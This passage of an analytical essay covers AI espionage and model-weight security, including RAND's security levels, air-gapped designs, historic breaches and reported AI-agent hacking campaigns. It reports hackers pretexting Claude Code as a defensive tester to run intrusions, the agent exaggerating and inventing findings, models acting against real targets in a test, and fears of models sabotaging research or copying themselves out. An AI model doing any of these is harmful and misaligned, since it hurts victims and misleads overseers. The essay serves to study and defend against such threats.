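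AI spies may also have different motives. Most atomic spies acted from conviction, and the Rosenbergs were executed for spying. A thief at a private company can expect a much lighter sentence, such as the year that Linwei Ding received, so money is more likely to be enough to motivate one. No foreign government today has the following among Western scientists that the Soviet Union had in the 1940s. But nationalism could motivate spies in a similar way, as could the belief that AI research should be open to everyone.

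Companies have already published many of the basic methods behind AI, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next. A spy therefore has less to steal than Fuchs did, and a rival may rediscover a secret method before any spy can deliver it, as happened with GCHQ's public-key cryptography. Experienced researchers' judgement about which ideas are worth trying is the hardest thing to steal, because they can't fully write it down.

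A finished AI model is much easier to copy than a weapon. In 1944 American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and Stalin ordered his engineers to copy them. Although the engineers had complete aircraft to take apart, their version did not fly until 1947. Someone who stole a model's weights could run them the same day on suitable chips. Once a developer offers a model to the public, competitors can also imitate it through distillation, without stealing the weights.

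AI also advances faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in 12 months, the lower end of OSTI's estimate. Moscow left the British report unused for about a year, and a stolen AI method might be obsolete after such a delay. A secret AI project may therefore need to stay secret for only a short time. At the Los Alamos rate, the chance that the imagined project would produce a spy is 52% over five years but 14% over one year.

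## Security that could stop a state, and where AI developers stand

The imagined project can't rule out that Ines or one of her colleagues will talk, but it can make the model's weights very hard to copy. The weights are a large file kept in a few known places, while traces of the project's methods are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND's 2024 report described what it would take to protect such a file from each class of attacker. People in the field now commonly use its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe how well an AI developer protects its weights.

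### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to reach model weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password, and others are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code. Experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Eight methods were probably beyond criminals and industrial spies but feasible for intelligence services. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may never have prepared for those eight.

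A thief needs only one way in, so excellent protection against hackers doesn't make up for a technician who takes bribes or a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. Each security level therefore combines digital, physical and personnel measures, and includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers |
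|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, a second check besides the password | |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centers | |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets people run the model but makes it hard to copy; searches for hidden devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations of capable intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones near the machines | 4 |
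| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

Layers of security are independent if getting through one doesn't help an attacker with the next. If each independent layer had an even chance of stopping an operation, one operation in four would get through two layers, one in 16 through four, and one in 256 through eight. Real layers often share a chip maker or an administrator, so a larger share of operations would get through.

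RAND expects an SL4 system to "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but says only that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. Even a system that likely stops any single attack could be breached over several years of repeated attempts. If SL4 stops nine in ten routine state operations and three states each try once a year, the chance that all six attempts in two years fail is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

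At SL4, hardware has to enforce the most important rules, because a capable state may have a zero-day for any piece of software. RAND also recommends that developers use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it wasn't ready for use in mid-2024.

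At SL5, the weights stay on an isolated network except when the developer's products need them. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so an engineer is not allowed to plug in a device, even to fix a critical fault. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this was necessary. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical.

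### Building an isolated network

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more concrete plan for reaching RAND's highest security level. The draft comes from a task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. RAND had assumed that customers would need to reach a leading model over the internet, which makes isolation very difficult. The draft focuses instead on a developer whose model is close to automating AI research. Such a model may be worth more inside the company than as a product, and it can work without an internet connection. The draft also covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, whereas RAND's 2024 report covered only model weights.

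If the imagined project followed the draft, Tomas would disconnect the data center from every outside network, a separation engineers call an air gap. Ines would work at a terminal in a guarded room at the office, and a private line would carry her commands to the data center. Two encryption devices from different makers, one behind the other, would protect the line, so a spy with a backdoor into one still couldn't read the traffic.

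Within this network, Tomas would set up a smaller one, which Thiergart and colleagues call a weight enclave, for the machines that hold the weights. These machines would run only programs that staff had tested and signed, and hardware at the enclave's exit would limit how much data could leave each second. If another site needed a copy of the weights, couriers would carry it there on encrypted disks.

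The project would still need new data and software from outside. It would hold these on separate machines while programs and people searched them for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether any long-distance line can be made safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If none can, a developer may be unable to spread one training run across several sites.

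Today's chips are another obstacle. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks. Better chips take years to develop. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that orders chips and buildings only after seeing proof of an attack would need much longer than that.

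Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an AI model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the building. A test run in July gives some reason to take this seriously. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, the UK's AI Security Institute ran the test 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. An air gap would have kept the models away from those targets. The institute had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately provided internet access, and the commentary doesn't mention any model trying to copy itself.

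### How attackers cross an air gap

Iran kept the control systems at its uranium enrichment plant in Natanz off the internet, but a program called Stuxnet still reached them. A Belarusian security company discovered it in 2010. Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks, used four zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor), and carried digital signatures that its makers had stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Security researchers traced its spread back to five Iranian organisations, so the attackers had probably infected suppliers and waited for someone to carry the program into the plant.

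Stuxnet did nothing harmful on most computers. When it found the Siemens equipment that ran the centrifuges, it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither has officially acknowledged this.

Stuxnet only had to get into a network, but a thief also has to get data out. In 2008 somebody plugged an infected USB stick into an American military laptop in the Middle East. The malware spread to classified networks and could have sent data from them to foreign servers. The Pentagon spent more than a year removing it. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of tools that attackers had built for isolated networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives.

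An air gap therefore forces a spy to get an object or a person across it. Removing the USB ports and searching everyone at the door makes this much harder. The searches have to be thorough, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes, enough for the weights of a large model.

### Signals that leak through walls

A computer also gives off faint radio waves, because its changing electric currents create changing electromagnetic fields. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed that an instrument in another part of the lab showed a spike whenever an encryption machine moved to the next letter. The spikes differed enough for him to work out the letters.

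The US Army doubted that these leaks mattered outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers recorded for an hour from across Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from the Army's code room, and a few hours later had recovered about three-quarters of the secret text. According to an NSA history, the Army thought that shielded machines would be too cumbersome and instead told commanders to control the area within 100 feet. The problem was largely forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. The American government later used the name TEMPEST for the study and prevention of such leaks. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a modified television could display the picture from a computer screen in another building.

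Leaks of this kind are usually slow. Suppose a spy outside the imagined project's data center can pick up ten bits a second. He would need about 50,000 years to receive two terabytes of weights, but only 26 seconds to receive a 256-bit encryption key. If he already had an encrypted copy of the weights, the key would let him decrypt it. A spy near the office might read Ines's notes about a new method off her screen.

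RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks would be against an AI developer. Thousands of chips working at once may drown out one another's signals, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say how advanced their equipment is. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want filters on the power supply and metal shielding around the racks that hold the weights.

### What a limit on outgoing data can protect

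The limit on how fast data can leave the enclave would work even if every other defence failed, because a thief can't send data faster than the hardware allows. At one megabyte a second, stealing two terabytes would take about 23 days.

| Secret | Size | Time at one megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full model weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| Weights at a quarter of the size | 0.5 terabytes | 6 days |
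| Description of a method | 10 kilobytes | A hundredth of a second |
| A sentence saying that the project exists | 100 bytes | A ten-thousandth of a second |

A thief may need only a smaller copy, because engineers can often store each number less precisely without making the model much worse. The project's staff would still have six days to notice the stream of data. If they reduced the limit to ten kilobytes a second, the smaller copy would take about 19 months and the full one more than six years.

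No practical limit on the line's speed can protect the methods in the same way. Tomas would have to restrict the line to one character every 200 seconds to make the 10-kilobyte description take 23 days to send, and nobody could work with that. A note about the project's progress is just as short, so a limit can't protect that either. A spy can learn that the project exists by seeing its cooling towers, without any access to the network.

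RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The answer depends partly on how much data the model legitimately sends out. Suppose a public chatbot gives a billion answers a day of four kilobytes each, or four terabytes in total. A thief who could hide stolen data in one hundredth of that traffic would have the full weights in 50 days.

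If only the imagined project's 200 staff use the model, and each receives 1,000 answers a day, its daily output is 0.8 gigabytes. With a limit at that level, a thief would need almost seven years to finish the theft, even if he took over the entire line. A model that works as an automated researcher might write 100 times as much, which would bring the time back down to 25 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the busiest systems inside the enclave and letting only conclusions or outline plans leave. Less capable models outside could then carry out the experiments.

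### What researchers would give up

Methods need a different kind of protection, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out for RAND in 2026. They found 44 ways to obtain methods. Stealing them could be very valuable, because better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Somebody who acquired two years' worth of methods could therefore get the same result with an eighth of the chips.

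The main defence is compartmentation, which becomes stricter at each level. At the two highest levels, developers would also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, and have them work in shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than protecting the weights would. A company can secure the weights without restricting most of its staff, but almost everyone in a research team handles methods.

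Much of what Ines would lose is small. She could no longer ask an AI assistant on an outside company's servers why her program had crashed. A free software package she can now install in a minute might take a week to pass inspection. She would have to leave her phone outside, and she couldn't ask a friend on another team whether he had already tried her idea. At conferences, she would have to avoid the subject she knew best.

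There are few public estimates of what this level of security would cost. As a rough guide, the servers and networks for the large training run would cost $5.3 billion, or about $1.1 billion a year if they stay useful for five years. Security measures that left them idle a tenth of the time would waste about $106 million a year, before counting shielded rooms, guards and researchers' lost time.

HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and moved dozens of employees to security and safety work. Better protection for model weights was one of the reasons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the decision was a precaution and not a response to an incident. If the length of the tasks that competitors' models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by about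 27% during a six-week delay.

### Thefts, leaks and copied answers

In the best-known intrusion at a leading AI developer, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 and gained access to discussions of methods, but not to the weights. According to The New York Times, the company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. Storing the weights in isolation would not have protected the discussions, because these took place on the forum.

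By RAND's count, the weights of leading AI models have leaked at least once and arguably twice. In 2023 somebody leaked Meta's language model after the company had given copies to researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a reduced-size version of an older model. No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a leading developer's weights, though such a theft could easily stay hidden.

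A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026, and called this the largest such campaign against it so far. If each exchange cost two cents, the campaign would have cost about $3 million, far less than training a leading model from scratch.

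Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to Alibaba, so this is weaker evidence than a court finding. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations of this kind. Distillation itself is a well-established technique that many companies use on their own models.

Competitors can distill a model only if they can query it, so nobody could copy the imagined project's model this way if outsiders never had access. Security staff would still have to protect the model's stored answers, because a spy who stole enough of them could use them to train another model. Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason.

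### How the leading developers rate

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to a Reuters account in Daily Sabah.

The rating is plausible, because people who spoke under their own names gave similar ones. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully" at SL3, which was well below what they needed against China. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4.

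Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in better ones, but believed that no leading developer had yet reached the necessary level. It told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments.

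A company at SL3 should be able to stop a criminal group but not a capable state's routine operations, though this doesn't prove that any state has succeeded. The rating covers only the security of model weights, so a company could reach SL4 while its researchers discussed their methods in an ordinary chat program.

### Whether the delay is worth it

After the forum breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to prevent China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. The company said his security concerns were not the reason and that it disagreed with much of what he said about its security.

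Aschenbrenner made his case to the public in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He argued that the methods mattered most at that moment, because researchers were inventing the ones that would lead to human-level AI. He expected the most important ones to reach China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved radically. He thought the weights would matter more once a model could do AI research by itself, since a thief could run many copies of it and catch up quickly. He wanted fully isolated data centers, secure government-style rooms for researchers, severe vetting, and testing by the NSA. He did not think private companies could manage this alone.

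The 24 months in his prediction ended in June 2026, and the public record doesn't show whether he was right. American prosecutors have proved one theft of files on AI hardware and software from Google, but China's developers could have discovered most methods themselves or learned them from new employees and published papers.

People who doubt that such security is feasible can point to governments' own failures. RAND wants SL5 to match the protection of America's most sensitive secrets, but also notes that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. An AI model is harder to protect than an archive, because most of its value comes from being used. One reply is that even an imperfect defence is useful if it delays a thief by a year, because the stolen model may no longer be among the best by then.

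The loss of speed is harder to dismiss. Aschenbrenner conceded that a 10% slowdown could seriously hurt one company competing with others. But he argued that the country would be better off if all of them accepted it, because keeping an advantage that grows at 90% of the usual speed is better than having all of it stolen.

Whether he is right depends on how much the security lowers the chance of theft and how much it slows developers down. Suppose a country's developers are 12 months ahead, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the chance of theft over the next two years is 50%, their expected lead is six months. Security that slows them by 10% would lose them 2.4 months of progress, leaving a lead of 9.6 months if nobody steals it. The security is worth having only if it reduces the chance of theft below 37.5%. If it slows them by 20%, it has to reduce the chance below about 17%.

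The bargain therefore makes sense to someone who thinks SL5 would usually work, but not to someone who thinks determined states will get in anyway. The case is stronger for protecting weights than methods, because an isolated network can make a large file much harder to steal while restricting daily work less. The calculation counts everything stolen as usable, so it overstates the benefit of security against a thief who lacks the chips to use what he takes.

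One careful developer can't secure a country's lead. If five companies have similar models and four of them reach SL5, a foreign service can steal from the fifth. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Such a requirement would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless domestic rivals. It would not bind developers abroad, and it would protect nothing if one of them published the weights of an equally good model.

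## How AI changes the contest between spies and secret-keepers

On RAND's scale, a routine operation by a capable state takes about 100 people and a year, so an intelligence service would rather target a famous AI developer than a logistics firm in a leased building. If software can do much of the work, the service has enough people to investigate both. By late 2026, hackers were using AI to look for flaws, break into networks and sort what they stole, and a former CIA officer had proposed using it to recruit people.

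### How well AI models attack in tests

Researchers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated company network and counting how many steps of an attack it completes. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models had gone from completing almost none of such an attack to more than half in 18 months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), which summarises the results, puts the cost of a full attempt at about £65. At that price, a spy could make one attempt on each of 10,000 organisations for £650,000. But no public model finished the attack, and the models did badly at working out how a program functions without its source code.

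In April the UK's AI Security Institute found that two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could carry out simulated intrusions from start to finish without human help. In July the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had promised to publish the model's weights later that month.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
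|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Known flaws in a browser component, out of 41, that the model used to run any code it liked | 0 | 20 on average |

The 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A spy with a one-in-ten chance of success can try again. If his attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the failures, ten attempts would give him a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would work only against a weakly defended network like the simulated one.

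The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so a spy who rents one of those models may get worse results than those in the table. A spy can run a published model like Kimi K3 on his own computers, where its maker can't see what he does with it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the test.

Finding an unknown flaw is a different skill from exploiting a known one. Anthropic reported that the preview version of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser by itself. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that developers' warnings about dangerous models are partly publicity, since these companies need enormous investment and compete for attention. Outsiders can at least check a claim about flaws, because the software's makers have to confirm and repair them. Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 statement about the threat Mythos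 posed to classified systems deserves less weight, because he was relaying what others had told him.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology and chemical companies, financial firms and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

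The hackers built software that gave the agent one task after another, and told the agent it was testing the targets' defences. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. It also wrote up its own work. Anthropic estimated that the agent had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

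If an agent does 80% of the work, the same staff can run five times as many operations, and at 90% they can run ten times as many. But this agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check what it reported. If checking doubled the 10% of the work left to people, the gain would fall from ten times to five. Anthropic's estimate also leaves out choosing the targets and building the software around the agent.

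Independent analysts pointed out that most of the hacking tools were ordinary and free, and that only the coordination and the volume were new. Other security researchers doubted that the agent had worked as independently as Anthropic described. They also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to check its account or look for the same hackers elsewhere. Only Anthropic had the agent's records, but it also sells the agent and may benefit if people think it is powerful. Its account is good evidence that hackers delegated much of a spying campaign to an AI agent, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage of the work the agent did and for who the hackers were.

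*Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a similar case from July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwan's government over four days. The agents mapped 21 systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream reported the attack but could not tell which AI model the hackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government agencies but did not say who was responsible.

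### Artex and the American agencies

The hackers in these campaigns had assembled their own systems. In July 2026 someone using the name Autumn-27 published Artex, a free program that organisations could use to test their own defences. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan the steps and carry them out. Artex doesn't include an AI model, so the user must connect one. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI found cheap models from DeepSeek were the most common in the copies that hackers controlled. The creator withdrew the program in October and denied any part in the attacks, but other people's copies still circulate.

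In October Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state, for using Artex to break into the backup service of the IT company ConnectWise. Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, reports that the group tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 Microsoft customers. Most of the attempts failed. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the figure refers only to attempts, whereas Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack "enabled access" to that many customers, which suggests that all the break-ins succeeded.

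On 13 November the FBI warned that some hackers using Artex had gone from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in less than three hours. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use it, including Salt Typhoon, which broke into American phone companies. Others are North Korean, and at least one is a criminal group that attacks financial firms, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). On 30 November CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure companies. It said the tools let hackers work faster and attack more organisations but did not change their techniques.

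On 4 December The New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using Artex against several government agencies. According to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, the Times connected Artex to suspected break-ins at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, summarises earlier reports that made the same allegation about a breach at the CIA.

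The breached CIA system was unclassified, and analysts used it to study public information. An American official told the Associated Press that the hackers obtained nothing classified. The FBI's alert did not link Artex to any of these agencies or blame a state, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations "politically motivated disinformation". Hindustan Times reported that it was unclear how serious the breaches were, and that Artex typically tries known flaws its targets haven't patched. The officials' suspicion is plausible, given what Microsoft says about Chinese groups, but it doesn't show that AI can get a spy into a classified or isolated network.

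Chinese hackers allegedly used a similar tool, Cairn, to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia, according to an Amazon report described in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). This case could prove more important if others confirm it, because patching known flaws would not have stopped the attack.

### An obscure name protects less

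A secret AI project would rely partly on nobody looking at it closely. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks AI agents remove this protection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he argues that skilled hackers used to be so scarce that they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automatic scans. Agents are cheap enough to use on any organisation, searching its forgotten web addresses, old software and archived pages.

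The tampered SolarWinds update could have reached nearly 18,000 customers. If a human analyst needed a day to study each customer's network, all of them would take about 80 years of work. If agents could study each network for £65, the price of the NCSC's simulated attack, the total would be less than £1.2 million. An intelligence service could then afford to search them all for the one logistics company that has thousands of AI chips.

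For now, such agents are easy to notice. In one run, Storm-0940 produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the NCSC says that these tools "trade stealth for speed" but warns that this may change. An intelligence service with a valuable backdoor has good reason not to let a noisy agent use it. If each use had a 5% chance of discovery instead of 1%, the chance of at least one discovery across ten victims would rise from about 10% to 40%. Today's agents are therefore better suited to looking for interesting targets than to staying hidden inside one for a year.

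The speed of AI agents threatens some secrets more than others. In one case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a store of keys and passwords. It could copy an encryption key or a description of a new training method in that time, but a hardware limit on outgoing data would cap how fast it could copy model weights.

### Reading everything that a service collects

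Intelligence services have long intercepted more than their analysts could read. An analyst who searched the intercepts for "training run" would miss a message saying "the new data order worked". A language model can search by meaning instead of exact words. An analyst could ask it which people seem to be training a large AI model, and it might connect that message with an electrician's complaint about an oversized substation. Models can also translate messages and transcribe calls.

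In 2011, the NSA was collecting 250 million internet communications a year. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take almost 1,200 analysts a full year. An AI model that costs $1 per million tokens could read them for $125,000 if the average message is 500 tokens long.

The harder problem is false alarms. Suppose that 250 of the 250 million messages concern a secret AI project, and that a cheap model finds 90% of these but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. The service gets 225 useful messages and about 250,000 useless ones. A better model then checks all of these, keeping 90% of the useful messages and removing 99% of the useless ones. This leaves about 2,700 messages, about 200 of them useful, and one analyst could read them all in three days. These numbers are invented. In practice, more messages would probably remain, because both models would tend to make the same mistakes.

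There is limited public evidence that intelligence services already do this. In March 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was training a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian calls and messages so that officers could ask it questions about the people they watched. It was unclear from the report whether the unit had begun using the model. In 2023 the CIA said it was building a chatbot to help American agencies search public information, a much less sensitive use.

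AI models cannot read encrypted messages. But if the discoveries behind the encryption warning of December 2026 ever let an intelligence service decrypt the traffic it has stored, the service could use models to read the messages and would no longer need years to do so.

### Recruiting people and watching them

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal in March, discusses what AI means for officers who recruit spies. Mulligan suggests giving a language model a target's social media posts, reports of earlier meetings and other background. The model could then advise the officer on which arguments to use, how to answer objections, where to meet and what to wear. If the target had complained online about her employer, for example, the officer could begin with that complaint.

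Mulligan cites studies in which models were already about as persuasive as people, though only in narrow settings. Changing someone's opinion in a short exchange is much easier than persuading them to commit a crime and keep it secret for years. Models may help most before the first meeting, with work such as choosing five promising people from a list of 200.

AI staff may also respond to an unusual appeal based on AI safety. Mulligan thinks many are torn about their work because they fear what the technology could do. He expects some to care little about rivalry with China because the danger of an uncontrolled AI seems so much greater to them. They would want to hear that only the United States can develop AI carefully and in line with human values. An intelligence officer from another country could make the same appeal for his own government, and it might persuade researchers who would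 never sell secrets for money.

Spies will also find it harder to meet their informants. Cameras have recorded city streets for decades, but nobody had time to watch all the footage. Face recognition lets a security service search months of recordings to see whom a suspect met. The service can also transcribe audio from phones and hidden microphones. Mulligan thinks there are limits to this. An officer can hide a memory card in a paper cup and drop the cup in the street for an informant to pick up. So many people drop litter that no service could investigate them all. But a service can investigate every cup dropped by a known foreign officer, so officers whom nobody suspects become more valuable.

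This surveillance helps the state that polices the area. It may therefore be harder for an American intelligence officer to run an informant at an AI company in Shanghai than for a Chinese one to do so in San Francisco, where the police face tighter limits on surveillance. A company can monitor its own offices, but not the café where an employee meets an old colleague.

### The case for human sources

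Despite these difficulties, Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. As AI makes interception and satellite analysis cheap, every serious service will have both, so neither will give any service much of an advantage. He compares this to horse betting, where gamblers with statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s. Once all serious gamblers had such models, the advantage came from judgement that the data did not capture. For spies, he thinks it will come from what only people can provide, such as a leader's intentions or the contents of an isolated computer.

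He also expects electronic sources to fill with false information. If a government makes ten fake phone calls for every real one, a service that intercepts them can't easily tell which are real without an informant who knows when the real call took place. The imagined project could likewise store ten false research notes for each true one, and a thief might waste months of computing on them. But Ines and her colleagues would need some way to recognise the true notes, and anyone who knew it would be worth recruiting.

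Third, he argues that AI may make electronic communication insecure, by breaking encryption or by imitating people convincingly, though spies could still exchange a memory card by hand.

Mulligan used to recruit spies for the CIA, so his conclusion favours his former profession, and he says the article is mostly about what officers should do, not what they do now. He also gives a reason to trust human sources less, which is that an informant without real access can use a language model to invent plausible reports and forge supporting documents. His argument that human sources become more valuable is still sound, but that doesn't make them easier to find. If surveillance stops half of all recruitments, each remaining informant matters more, but the service learns less overall. When a project isolates its network, spies who can't reach the computers will put more effort into reaching the staff.

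### What defenders gain

A company can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software before anyone exploits them. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for programs that do this automatically. The programs found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task, while a spy may pay millions of dollars for a single way into a phone.

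AI may also help to replace old code. Many serious flaws in software written in older programming languages occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, as happened in the code that let Pegasus into iPhones. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Memory mistakes fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because Google's programmers wrote new code in safer languages. DARPA is now paying researchers to automate the translation of old code into Rust. The translated program has to behave exactly like the old one, so checking it could take longer than producing it.

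Defenders can trace some AI-run attacks more easily than human ones. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign because the hackers had used its service, which kept records. But defenders need the company that runs the model to cooperate. Lee argues that the makers of Chinese models don't report crimes involving their products, and a hacker who downloads a model leaves no records with its maker. The popularity of DeepSeek among Artex users suggests that this advantage is already shrinking, although the models' low price, which the FBI also mentions, may be part of the reason they are popular.

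Decoys can also catch noisy agents. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon recorded AI agents on its decoy computers, according to IBTimes UK. The agents were looking for login keys to commercial AI models, and the hackers running them used stolen keys to pay for more searching. Tomas could set up a server that appears to hold a backup of the model weights. No employee would have a reason to open it, so any visit would almost certainly come from an intruder.

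When an attack takes minutes, defenders need to act quickly as well as notice the intruder. Roth notes that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to switch off an important system may take an hour. CISA therefore recommends choosing in advance who may act and what they may do. For the imagined project, that could mean letting a technician disconnect the data center at three in the morning without first asking permission, and accepting that some false alarms will interrupt a training run.

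Organisations that don't make their own models can also lose access to the best ones. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from the others, so it switched the models off for everyone. Defenders in allied countries lost them without warning.

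### Which side gains first

Suppose an important program has 100 serious flaws, and a spy with a good AI model has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the program's makers repair 90 of them, the spy still has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If they repair 99, his chance falls to 50%. Repairs therefore give almost no protection from a determined spy until nearly all the flaws are fixed. Meanwhile, programmers keep adding new code, much of it written by AI, and some of the new code has flaws.

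This suggests that AI will help spies first and defenders later, at least in software. The benefit to defenders may never reach equipment whose owners don't install patches.

| Effect of AI | Who gains | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attacks through known flaws | Spies | Until the owner patches; possibly years for neglected systems |
| Cheap searches for unknown flaws | Spies first, then defenders | The change comes when few flaws remain, perhaps in several years for well-kept software |
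| Sorting of intercepted messages | Spies | Lasting, wherever the text is readable |
| Advice on approaching recruits | Spies, modestly | Uncertain |
| Analysis of camera recordings | The state that controls the streets | Lasting |
| False documents and calls | Secret-keepers | Until spies can detect them cheaply or recruit someone who knows |

The periods are guesses, since nobody has measured how quickly all the flaws in a large program run out.

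Leading AI developers have one advantage over other secret-keepers, which is that they often finish a model months before anyone outside can use it. They can then search their own systems for flaws with a better tool than their attackers have. A secret project could do the same without showing its code to an outside company. But to fix what the model found, it would have to pause work while it replaced software and retired old servers. A spy who stole the model's weights in the meantime could use the model to look for the flaws that remained.

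## What follows for strategy if secrecy fails

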